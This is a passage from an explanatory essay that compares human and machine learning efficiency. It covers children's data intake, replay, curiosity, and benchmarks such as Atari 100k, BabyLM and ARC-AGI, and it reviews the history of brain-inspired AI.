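A deeper uncertainty is how much experience can happen in parallel. Ten copies of a system with the ability of an eight-year-old could each spend an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking programme or building sandcastles in a simulation. If developers could merge what all ten had learned into one system, ten hours of childhood experience would take one hour. Training for ordinary neural networks already combines lessons from thousands of examples at once. Brains can't do this, but animals have no way to copy and merge themselves, so this doesn't show that their learning algorithm prevents it. However, some things have to be learned in order, however many copies there are. For example, a student who hasn't learned multiplication can't make much sense of exponents.

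If little of a system's upbringing could happen in parallel, the system might still develop faster than a person because its chips ran the same algorithm faster. Byrnes also thinks thirty years is more than necessary, because the smartest 15-year-olds are better programmers than most adults. He guesses that developers would need only one or two full-length upbringings, plus many smaller experiments, as with GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained at full size only once.

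The engineering around the training could take longer than the training itself. In 2021 Byrnes guessed that turning a researcher's first working code into a polished system that runs well on many chips would take three to six years. Deep learning had taken about seven, from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, and he thought a successor would get there faster by using deep learning's tools and trained staff. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which he revised in January 2026, allows "only a couple years" for this work and the training together.

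## Why do people learn from so little data?

An AI that grew up in two weeks would have to learn from about as much experience as a child gets in years. LLMs need far more data than that. Their learning algorithms may be worse, but there are other possible reasons. People learn from what they see and touch as well as from words, and they choose much of what they learn from. Their brains also seem to go over past experiences during rest, which reduces the data they need but takes more computation.

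### Words heard and tokens read

An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Frank (2023) compares the number of tokens LLMs are trained on with the number of words people take in. Children hear up to about a million words a month, though those who grow up with little language around them hear about a tenth of that. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reports the amount of training data for a newer model, Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B.

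| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 6 million to 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who heard little and doesn't read | 30 million |
| Twenty-year-old who heard a lot and reads a lot | 400 million |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion |

The Llama model trained on about 22,000 times as many words as the keen reader has taken in, and about 300,000 times as many as the adult who heard the least. A person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 820,000 years to hear them all.

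Some of that extra data pays for the model's much broader knowledge, but the gap is also large for a narrower skill. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks small models on a grammar test where guessing scores about 50%. The two models scored 74% and 81% at the end of training, after some 3 × 10^11 tokens, while a 13-year-old has heard around 10^8 words. The paper treats this as a rough comparison only, because children learn from conversation and the models learned from adult writing. (The next section looks at models that developers trained on human-sized amounts of text.)

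Children also get better at learning as they grow. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between 8 and 36 months of age. If every word children heard counted equally, their accumulated evidence would grow in proportion to age. In the model that fits best, it grows as the 10.6th power of age or faster, so doubling a child's age multiplies it at least 1,500-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. When Frank trained versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on 0.5 to 24 million words of speech to children, the exponent stayed near 1.

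Part of the acceleration may come from a maturing brain, or from better control of the mouth, since the reports cover only words that children say. Children also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. An AI could plausibly do the same, and LLMs do learn new tasks from a few examples, but usually only after training on far more data than a child receives.

### What a child sees

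Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognition networks who started a company that builds AI to understand the physical world, thinks that counting words misses most of what children learn from. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he calculated that an LLM trains on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child's brain has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much as the LLM.

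Later versions of this comparison have a smaller gap. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun's estimate that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about the same as all the text on the internet.

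The calculation depends on where along the visual pathway one measures. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the optic nerve could carry at most 100 million bits a second if all of its million fibres fired rapidly. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report an estimate of 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. *The restless brain* estimates that one million bits a second leave the retina, and that only 10,000 of them reach the layer of visual cortex that receives the eyes' signals.

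| Estimate | Bytes per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 20 million | 10^15 |
| Optic nerve at full capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 12.5 million | 7 × 10^14 |
| Guinea pig recordings, scaled up (Xie and Alanwar) | 1.25 million | 7 × 10^13 |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 125,000 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 1,250 | 7 × 10^10 |

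So a four-year-old has received anywhere from about fifty times as much data as an LLM to about a three-hundredth as much.

### What a byte is worth

A learner can also get more from a byte of text than from a byte of vision. A character of English takes up a byte, but it is so predictable from the surrounding text that it carries only about one bit of new information. Video is even more redundant, because each frame looks much like the one before.

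Fridman raised a related objection in the interview, that language is already compressed. A sentence can state the result of years of other people's work. "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C" contains about 37 bits, yet sailors saw shipmates die of scurvy for centuries without working out the cause. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of a much richer world, and that most knowledge comes from observing that world and interacting with it. Very little text describes how hard to grip a wet cup, for example. Whether a byte of text or a byte of sensory data is more useful depends on what the learner has to do.

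Zheng and Meister think that the brain keeps very little of what the eyes send. In one of their examples, experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the animals saw only about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible line angles. A kitten whose brain adapted perfectly to this world would have learned log2(180/40), or about two bits. Recognising thousands of objects presumably takes far more, so the example is weak evidence about most visual learning. They also estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second. Thirty years of waking life at that rate comes to less than a gigabyte, and Scientific American reports that the pair calculated that everything a person learns would fit on a small thumb drive. Critics accept the figure for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which involves a much larger share of the nervous system.

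People born blind can become lawyers or mathematicians, so a child doesn't need 10^14 bytes of visual data to become generally intelligent. This is true even though, by an old estimate that Xie and Alanwar reproduce, the eyes supply about 90% of the information from the senses. Blind people also learn a lot about how things look. Their judgments of animals' shape, texture and size largely match those of sighted people, though they differ more on colour. But blind children still hear, touch and move, and the same estimate implies that hearing and touch alone would deliver nearly 10^13 bytes by age four.

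The two comparisons disagree because one counts only language, while the other counts raw signals before the brain discards most of them. LeCun's point weakens the claim that people are extraordinarily sample-efficient. It does not affect the claim about compute, because the estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime already includes all of the brain's visual processing.

### Learning from one child's camera

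Researchers can test some of this by training a model on recordings of a child's experience. In the SAYCam project, three children wore head cameras for about two hours a week from the age of roughly six months to two and a half years. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from one of them, known as S, which covered about 1% of the child's waking time over the period.

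One network in their model turned a video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for something an adult said. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames, only one of which showed a ball. It chose correctly about 60% of the time on 22 categories, where guessing would score 25%. It did much worse on pictures of objects from outside the child's home.

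The result was good evidence that a general-purpose learner can connect some words to objects without built-in knowledge of language. The model was still far behind a two-year-old, who can say hundreds of words and combine them. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work with automatic transcripts of about 500 hours of video from all three children. Models learned words from each child's recordings, though their performance varied by child.

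Since then, researchers have tried giving the model more structure. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) used training that favours tracking whole objects over time, as infants seem to do, and improved on the 2024 model by 2.6 percentage points. That is a small gain for an ability that many psychologists think is innate. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts from individual children, without video. These models improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but did less well on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

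Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that the 2024 model had gone through its shuffled data up to 400 times, whereas a child sees each moment once. Researchers have responded with an experiment on replay, described below.

### Acting and choosing where to look

The camera models had another handicap, because they couldn't move or reach for anything. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein compared ten pairs of kittens that had spent most of their lives in the dark. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, pulling the other in a gondola attached to its harness. Both saw nearly the same moving stripes, but only the walker controlled the movement. After about thirty hours, the walkers put out their paws as they approached a surface and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passengers did neither, although they caught up after two days of moving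 freely in the light.

A likely explanation is that a walking kitten can predict how the view should change with each step and learn when its predictions are wrong. Boredom could also have played a part, because Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens held still could learn to judge depth if they had interesting moving objects to watch.

Action also lets a learner improve its own data. In a 2018 study, Sven Bambach, Linda Smith and colleagues recorded what toddlers and their parents saw while playing with the same toys in the same room, then trained image-recognition networks on each set of views. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys better. Toddlers hold things close, so a toy often fills their view, and they see it from more unusual angles. The video from child S must have some of this advantage, since the child decided where to point the camera.

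In principle, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far less data. Suppose it has to find where "no" changes to "yes" on a line of a million positions. With random examples, it needs around a million to find the exact point. If it picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and find the point with twenty. Its compute falls almost as much as its data, provided that choosing the next example takes little compute. Few real problems can be halved this way, but a child who wonders whether a switch controls a lamp can find out by pressing the switch.

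An AI could copy some of this without acting, by training on video from people who chose well. Learning from its own actions is harder to arrange. A robot gathers experience only as fast as it can move, so a company would need many robots or a simulated world, and simulation also takes computation. Drawing a detailed scene in real time can easily use a gaming GPU's full capacity. If Byrnes is right that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough for a human-level mind, a realistic simulated childhood could use as much computation as the learner. If the learner ran at 10^15 FLOP/s, the same simulation would use only a tenth as much as the learner. Experiments take far fewer resources for an AI that works with software, because it can write a program and run it.

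### Curiosity

A learner that can choose its experience also needs a way to decide what to try. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-old infants either events that seemed impossible, such as a ball passing through a solid wall or a toy car floating in the air, or similar but ordinary events. When the experimenters then demonstrated that the object made a particular sound, infants learned this only if the object had just done something surprising. The infants also explored the surprising objects more, and in ways that suited the surprise, tending to bang the ball that had gone through the wall and drop the car that had floated.

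The obvious explanation is that surprise reveals a mistake in the infant's picture of the world, and that correcting a mistake teaches the infant more than confirming what it expected. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues applied this idea to a program by rewarding it whenever it failed to predict the result of its own action. With no reward for winning, the program learned to get through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

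But rewarding a program for surprise can fail, because random noise is always surprising and never teaches anything. When Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and let the program change the channel, the program took much longer to learn the way out. Infants seem to avoid this problem. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that seven- and eight-month-olds looked away soonest from events that were either very predictable or very surprising. A better rule for machines is therefore to seek out what they can still learn, though that is harder to measure than surprise.

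Curiosity does not guarantee that a program will learn from little data. Burda's group used it to beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very few rewards, but the program needed nearly two billion frames, or about a year of play.

The best evidence that selecting examples helps ordinary training comes from Sören Mindermann and colleagues (2022). Their method picks examples that the model hasn't learned yet but could. It compares the model's errors with those of a small model trained on separate data, which helps it skip examples that are just noise. On a large set of clothing photographs from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than training on randomly shuffled examples.

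Training only on selected examples reduces compute by less than it reduces training steps, because something has to score the examples first. Training on an example takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it. A developer who runs the model on ten examples and trains only on the best one therefore uses 10 units of compute for scoring and 3 for training, compared with 30 for training on all ten. That reduces compute by a factor of 2.3, and even much stricter selection could never reduce it by more than a factor of three. With a scoring model a tenth of the size, the total would fall to 4 units, a reduction by a factor of 7.5. An infant who picks up one toy and ignores nine others saves even more, since the infant's brain never has to process what those nine would have done.

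### Replay during rest and sleep

A learner can also use each experience more than once. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded place cells in the hippocampus while rats explored and then slept. Cells that had fired together during exploration tended to fire together again during sleep. In 2002 Albert Lee and Wilson found that the cells fired during sleep in the same order as they had while the rat was running, but about twenty times faster.

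These bursts seem to matter for memory. When Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used brief electrical pulses to interrupt the hippocampal activity that accompanies replay in sleeping rats, the rats were slower to learn which arms of a maze held food. Rats that received the same pulses at other moments learned normally. According to a theory that McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995, the hippocampus stores events quickly and then repeats them to the cortex, mixed with older memories. This lets the cortex learn slowly, without new memories overwriting old ones.

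AI developers have used replay for decades. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games kept its most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them, using each experience about eight times on average. This took roughly eight times as much training computation as using each experience once, but replay raised the program's score on the game Breakout from 10 to 317.

The answer to Bowers measures the same trade-off on the child-video data. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, fed a model the video from child S once, in the order the child lived it:

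| Training | Accuracy (guessing scores 25%) |
|---|---|
| One pass, no replay | 27.5% |
| One pass with replay, about six visits to each item | 36.4% |
| The same amount of training, with the video divided into events and extra learning from images alone | 43.4% |
| 400 passes in shuffled order | 57.3% |

The model learned almost nothing from one pass without replay. Replay helped, and organising the memories better helped about as much again without adding training steps. But the best result came from visiting each item more than sixty times as often as the replay versions did. The memory was also large, with room for up to 60% of the video stream.

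Brains probably can't replay experience hundreds of times. A person who replayed the day at twenty times normal speed through eight hours of sleep would cover 160 hours of experience, or ten passes over a sixteen-hour day. Real replay comes in short bursts with gaps between them, so the number of complete passes is probably much lower, even counting the replay that happens while animals are awake. An algorithm that needs 400 passes is therefore a poor model of how children learn, even if it scores well.

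The brain also seems to need little extra computation for replay. Lifetime compute already includes sleep, which adds only about 50% to the computation done while awake. A burst of activity lasting a tenth of a second can represent two seconds of running, perhaps because the hippocampus repeats a summary of the event and leaves out most of the sensory detail. Most machine replay repeats the network's full computation on every stored example. An AI that replayed summaries might avoid much of that computation, but it would have to choose what to keep before it knew what would matter later.

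## How close have machines come to human data efficiency?

On some narrow tasks, machines already learn about as well as people do from a similar amount of data. An early example came in 2015, when Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested people and programs on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each test gave one example of an unfamiliar character and asked for its match among twenty characters in someone else's handwriting. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, a program that treated each character as a series of pen strokes 3.3%, and a deep network 8%. But the researchers had built the idea of pen strokes into the first program and trained it on 30 other alphabets. So a computer can learn a simple concept from one example if it starts with the right assumptions, but assumptions about pen strokes are only useful for handwriting.

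Since then, researchers have tested machines on harder tasks in games, language and abstract puzzles. The argument from the brain is mainly about compute, so it matters whether each method saved compute or only data.

### Two hours of Atari

In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program learns each of 26 old video games from 100,000 steps of play. That is about 111 minutes, roughly as long as a professional games tester practiced before setting the human scores. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the tester's level. DQN, a 2015 DeepMind program, played each game for 925 hours and averaged 2.20.

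Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the tester on both the mean and the median after two hours. It learns a model of the game and uses it to try out moves before making them. One network turns the last few screen images into a list of numbers that describes the situation. Another takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the next situation and the reward. Further networks estimate which moves look promising and how many points the program will eventually collect. Before each move, the program runs 50 simulations, which gradually build up a tree of imagined moves. They favour moves that look good and moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, and the program usually plays the one they visited most. (This is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind also used in its Go programs.)

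The search also produces training data. The networks learn to predict the result of its 50 simulations without running them, so the next search starts from better predictions.

DeepMind's MuZero already worked this way, but it averaged only 0.56 after two hours of play. Its model of the game learned only from a few signals that carry little information, such as the reward. EfficientZero also compares the situation it predicted with the one that followed, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. When Ye and colleagues removed this comparison, EfficientZero's average fell from 1.94 to 0.88.

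EfficientZero also makes two smaller changes. The first is to predict the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, it's easy to see that a player who isn't moving will miss the ball, but hard to tell on exactly which frame. The second is to rerun its search on old recordings, because they show how an earlier, weaker version of the program played. Removing either change lowered the average score to about 1.5.

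Two later agents have scored higher. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which doesn't use search. BBF has a much larger network than earlier agents without search, and it partly resets the network every 40,000 updates so that early experience doesn't dominate. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the search but needed fewer simulations.

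| Agent | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 925 hours | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF (2023) | 2 hours | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 |

The means make these agents look better than they are, because a few enormous scores raise the average. Breakout and Demon Attack account for about two-fifths of EfficientZero V2's mean. EfficientZero V2 beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games, only one more than EfficientZero did. It scored about 100 on Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571, and zero on Freeway. Both games give few rewards, so a program that explores at random rarely finds out what earns points.

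The human tester had two hours of practice with each game, but also a lifetime of experience with objects, ladders and enemies. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer rely on this kind of experience, and the time people took to finish it rose from about 2 minutes to over 20. EfficientZero and BBF start with no such knowledge, so in one respect their task is harder than the tester's was.

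### What the games cost in computation

EfficientZero used less compute, as well as less data, than its predecessor, MuZero. Ye and colleagues report that MuZero took 64 of Google's AI chips 12 hours to learn one game, while EfficientZero took four GPUs seven hours. BBF used even less compute, taking half of an Nvidia A100 GPU ten hours. An A100 performs at most 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so BBF uses no more than about 6 × 10^18 FLOP per game. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform slightly more than that in two hours.

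At the central estimate, then, BBF has already learned single games to about human level with no more data or compute than a person uses while practising. This is the best case for machine efficiency in the literature, but it is very narrow. BBF learns only one game in each training run, while the player's brain also controls a body and retains everything else the player knows.

The agents need less play mainly because they do more computation on each step of it. BBF trains on each step about 256 times and EfficientZero about 300 times, compared with eight for DQN. People probably replay each day's experience fewer than ten times, so these agents don't learn the way people do.

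The extra computation eventually improves scores very little. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF's network on the same game and averaged their estimates. They used a less compute-intensive version of BBF that trains on each step a quarter as often. The ensemble raised the score, averaged over the middle half of results, from 0.84 to 0.96, but took about eight times as much GPU time. Making one network about five times larger instead lowered the score to 0.72 and took 14 times as much GPU time.

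Other recent work has aimed more for generality than for record scores. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which learns a model of its world and practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, from controlling simulated robots to collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. But finding diamonds took tens of millions of steps, equivalent to weeks of play. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists Dreamer's published mean on the two-hour Atari test as 1.25, about half of EfficientZero V2's. Larger versions of Dreamer score higher and need less experience, so here too, using more compute improves data efficiency.

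Dreamer learns each task from scratch. People carry knowledge from one game to the next, so a more human-like agent would get better at learning games as it played more of them. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a single model for all the Atari games reached 110% of the human score, while an earlier agent, STORM, scored 114% when the same researchers ran it. Sharing one model across the games halved the model size but didn't improve the scores.

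### Language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on about as many words as a child takes in. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants to the "Strict" track train on fewer than 100 million words and entrants to "Strict-Small" on fewer than 10 million. These limits roughly match what a 13-year-old and a five-year-old have heard.

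According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first year's training text was the kind of language children encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. But the models in these tracks get only text, while a child also sees what people are talking about and can reply.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one small way, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. In 2023 the organisers, led by Alex Warstadt, reported that the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. The winner in both tracks was a network in which each layer learned which earlier layers to take input from. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the training text from easy to hard, but this mostly failed.

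The most successful methods since then have changed the model's training task. Most LLMs learn to predict the next word, while a masked language model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The best entry of 2024 combined the two training tasks. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner in Strict-Small for language tasks was a masked model that adjusts which words it hides as training goes on. Masking probably helps because each pass over a sentence can hide different words, which creates new training examples from the same text.

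The rules now limit training to ten passes over the text but set no limit on FLOP. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more compute tended to do better, so some of the progress in this contest comes from using more compute on the same words, as in Atari.

The total training compute is still tiny. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 million parameters that reads 100 million words ten times uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much in 13 minutes. At that rate, a 13-year-old's brain has done about 500,000 times as much.

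BabyLM models use less data and compute than ordinary LLMs, but what they learn is mostly grammar. A child also learns to see, walk, argue and make friends, and can explain what a sentence means. BabyLM is good evidence that a human-sized sample of text contains enough information to learn much of English grammar, but much weaker evidence that such a sample is enough to learn to reason.

The 2026 BabyLM contest will test whether the methods work beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese, and separate organisers have run *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

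### Tiny networks and abstract puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20% until 2024.

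In 2025, two very small networks did surprisingly well without training on any text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading LLM. It combines a slow module with a fast one, a design inspired by how brain regions work at different speeds. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark.

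ARC Prize then tested which parts of the model produced the score and found that the design borrowed from the brain mattered little. An ordinary network of the same size did about as well. Most of the gain came from a loop that feeds the network's answer back in to be improved. One extra round raised the score on public puzzles by 13 percentage points. Using altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, was also important. HRM used 1,000 copies, but about 300 were enough.

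Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea further in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. TRM scored 40% on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, it scored 6%, compared with 2% for HRM and about 60% for an average person.

TRM's training took about three days on four H100 GPUs, or at most 10^21 FLOP. That is a 500,000th of Grok 4's training compute, but it is also about twelve days of a brain's computation, for puzzles that most people attempt in minutes. Both networks also have to train on the example grids of every puzzle they will attempt. TRM would need more training to attempt a new puzzle, whereas a person could look at the examples. Large pretrained models have since scored much higher than TRM, with ARC Prize confirming a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1.

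### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released by Chollet's group in March 2026, is the most direct comparison yet of how people and machines use experience. Its small games are played on a 64-by-64 grid and come with no instructions, so the player must work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations and 55 for a private competition.

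The score depends on how many actions the player needs, including the ones it spends exploring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each completed level as:

(human actions ÷ AI's actions)²

The human figure comes from people playing for the first time. If they needed 20 actions, an AI that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. An AI that beats the human figure can score up to 115% on a level. Later levels count for more in the score for the whole game, which can't exceed 100%.

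Scores rose very quickly:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapter harness | 99.9% |

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's report on the September results, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. If Astra finished every level at the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human figure.

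The adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which is the text it can take into account at one time. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, which suggests that its lower score came largely from losing track of what it had found out. With the adapter, Astra used about as many actions as a first-time human player.

But the benchmark counts only actions in the game, and a model can do any amount of computation between them. An agent that computes for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately. So these results show a saving only in data. Researchers have to measure computation separately, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) does by counting tokens. The private competition limits entrants to one GPU and nine hours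 with no internet connection, while frontier models have unlimited time and computing power on the public games (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026).

### Whether a pretrained model's quick learning counts

GPT-6 Astra had trained on a vast amount of text before it started ARC-AGI-3, so comparing it with people may be unfair.

Defenders of the comparison can point out that the human players also had a head start, from evolution and decades of ordinary life. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, which makes sense if the question is how fast a system learns a new task given what it already knows. Astra is close to human level by that measure, at least in these games, which is fairly strong evidence against the view that LLMs can't learn new things quickly.

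The argument from the brain, though, is about everything a learner uses in a lifetime, so pretraining counts too. Even Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B trained on about 20,000 times as many words as a keen reader takes in by age twenty, and Astra probably trained on at least as many. If a model learns quickly only after that much reading, its quick learning doesn't show that a far more compute-efficient algorithm exists.

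The pretraining may also have included practice for the test. The evaluation games are new, but companies can build thousands of similar games and train on them. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could come from better general learning, such practice, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

As far as is publicly known, Astra learns a game's rules by keeping notes in its context, and playing doesn't change its weights. By contrast, a person who plays for an afternoon still knows the game a month later and may be better at the next game they try.

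Some researchers would say that data efficiency has no bearing on intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers learning efficiency as one of six definitions but prefers one that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the predictions. By that standard, how much data a system learned from doesn't affect whether it is intelligent. That may be a sensible way to compare finished systems, but it doesn't help us decide whether they could be built with less compute.

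### How far the methods have spread

No system trained on about as much data as a human gets has yet shown general ability. The only systems above that can hold a conversation, write software and play an unfamiliar game are LLMs, and they used by far the most data and compute.

This is partly because the advantage of data-efficient methods shrinks when data is plentiful. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2's lead over other agents narrowed as they all got more experience. Schwarzer and colleagues found that another agent, SR-SPR, led a simpler version of itself early on, but the lead faded by the time both had played for a million steps. A company with trillions of words to train on has little reason to adopt techniques that work best with 100 million words.

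The reasons also differ by method. Tree search with a learned model works well when the possible moves are few and the score is clear, as in Atari, but it's harder to apply to running a business. Wang and colleagues did extend it to 40 simulated robot-control tasks, some with many joints to control at once, and their EfficientZero V2 did well with 50,000 to 200,000 steps of experience. HRM and TRM produce grids, not text. The companies behind the largest LLMs still train them mainly to predict the next token, not to fill in masked words.

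Researchers are trying to apply some of these ideas to language models. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, for instance, tests networks that reuse the same layers, much as TRM does, on the amounts of text used in BabyLM. Such a network could stay small and do more computation on each word, which would save data but not necessarily compute. Robot makers have more reason than LLM companies to accept that tradeoff, because their data is slow to collect.

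## What has brain-inspired AI achieved so far?

Few of the data-efficient methods in the last section came from studying brains. EfficientZero's tree search came from Go programs, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model got little of its score from the features its designers borrowed from neuroscience. But engineers have taken ideas from the brain since the 1940s, and some have spent decades and large sums looking for the brain's general method of learning. Their record is some of the best evidence on step 6 of the argument, the claim that people can find an algorithm about as good as the brain's.

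### Which came first, the brain or the algorithm

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, trace the major leaps in AI to neuroscience. The paper grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025, and its lead author is the neuroscientist who argued in 2019 that much of what animals can do is innate. For two of AI's founding ideas, the dates fit this history. For several later ones, the algorithm came before the finding about brains:

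| Idea | Finding about brains | Algorithm | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Neurons fire all-or-nothing spikes (by the 1920s) | McCulloch and Pitts, 1943 | Brain |
| Convolutional network | Cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in one small area (1959) | Fukushima, 1980 | Brain |
| Temporal-difference learning | Dopamine cells signal errors in predicting reward (1990s) | Sutton, 1988 | Algorithm |
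| Experience replay | Sleeping rats replay their day (1994) | Lin, 1992 | Algorithm |
| Learning the whole range of possible rewards | Some dopamine cells are more optimistic than others (2020) | Bellemare and colleagues, 2017 | Algorithm |

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated a neuron as a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are on. With two inputs, a switch that needs both computes "and", and a switch that needs only one computes "or". If some inputs can also block a switch, a large enough network can compute any logical formula. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt made the strengths of the inputs adjustable, so that a network could learn from its mistakes. The historian of science Matthew Cobb, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), calls McCulloch and Pitts's model "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems.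 He may well be right, but the model has still been very useful to AI.

Convolutional networks are the best evidence that ideas from the brain can make AI more efficient. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle in one small part of the view, and others that respond to the same edge over a slightly larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on these two types of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes using backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight contributed to an error.

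Suppose a neural network layer processes an image of 200 by 200 pixels and has one unit for each of the 40,000 pixels. If each unit is connected to the whole image, the layer has 1.6 billion weights and performs as many multiplications. If each unit is connected only to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and all units share the same 25 weights, the layer performs one million multiplications, which is 1,600 times fewer. The network also has far fewer weights to learn, so it needs less data. Only part of this design came from the brain. Cells in different places in the cortex have no known way to share weights, and backpropagation, the method used to train the network, came from mathematics and engineering.

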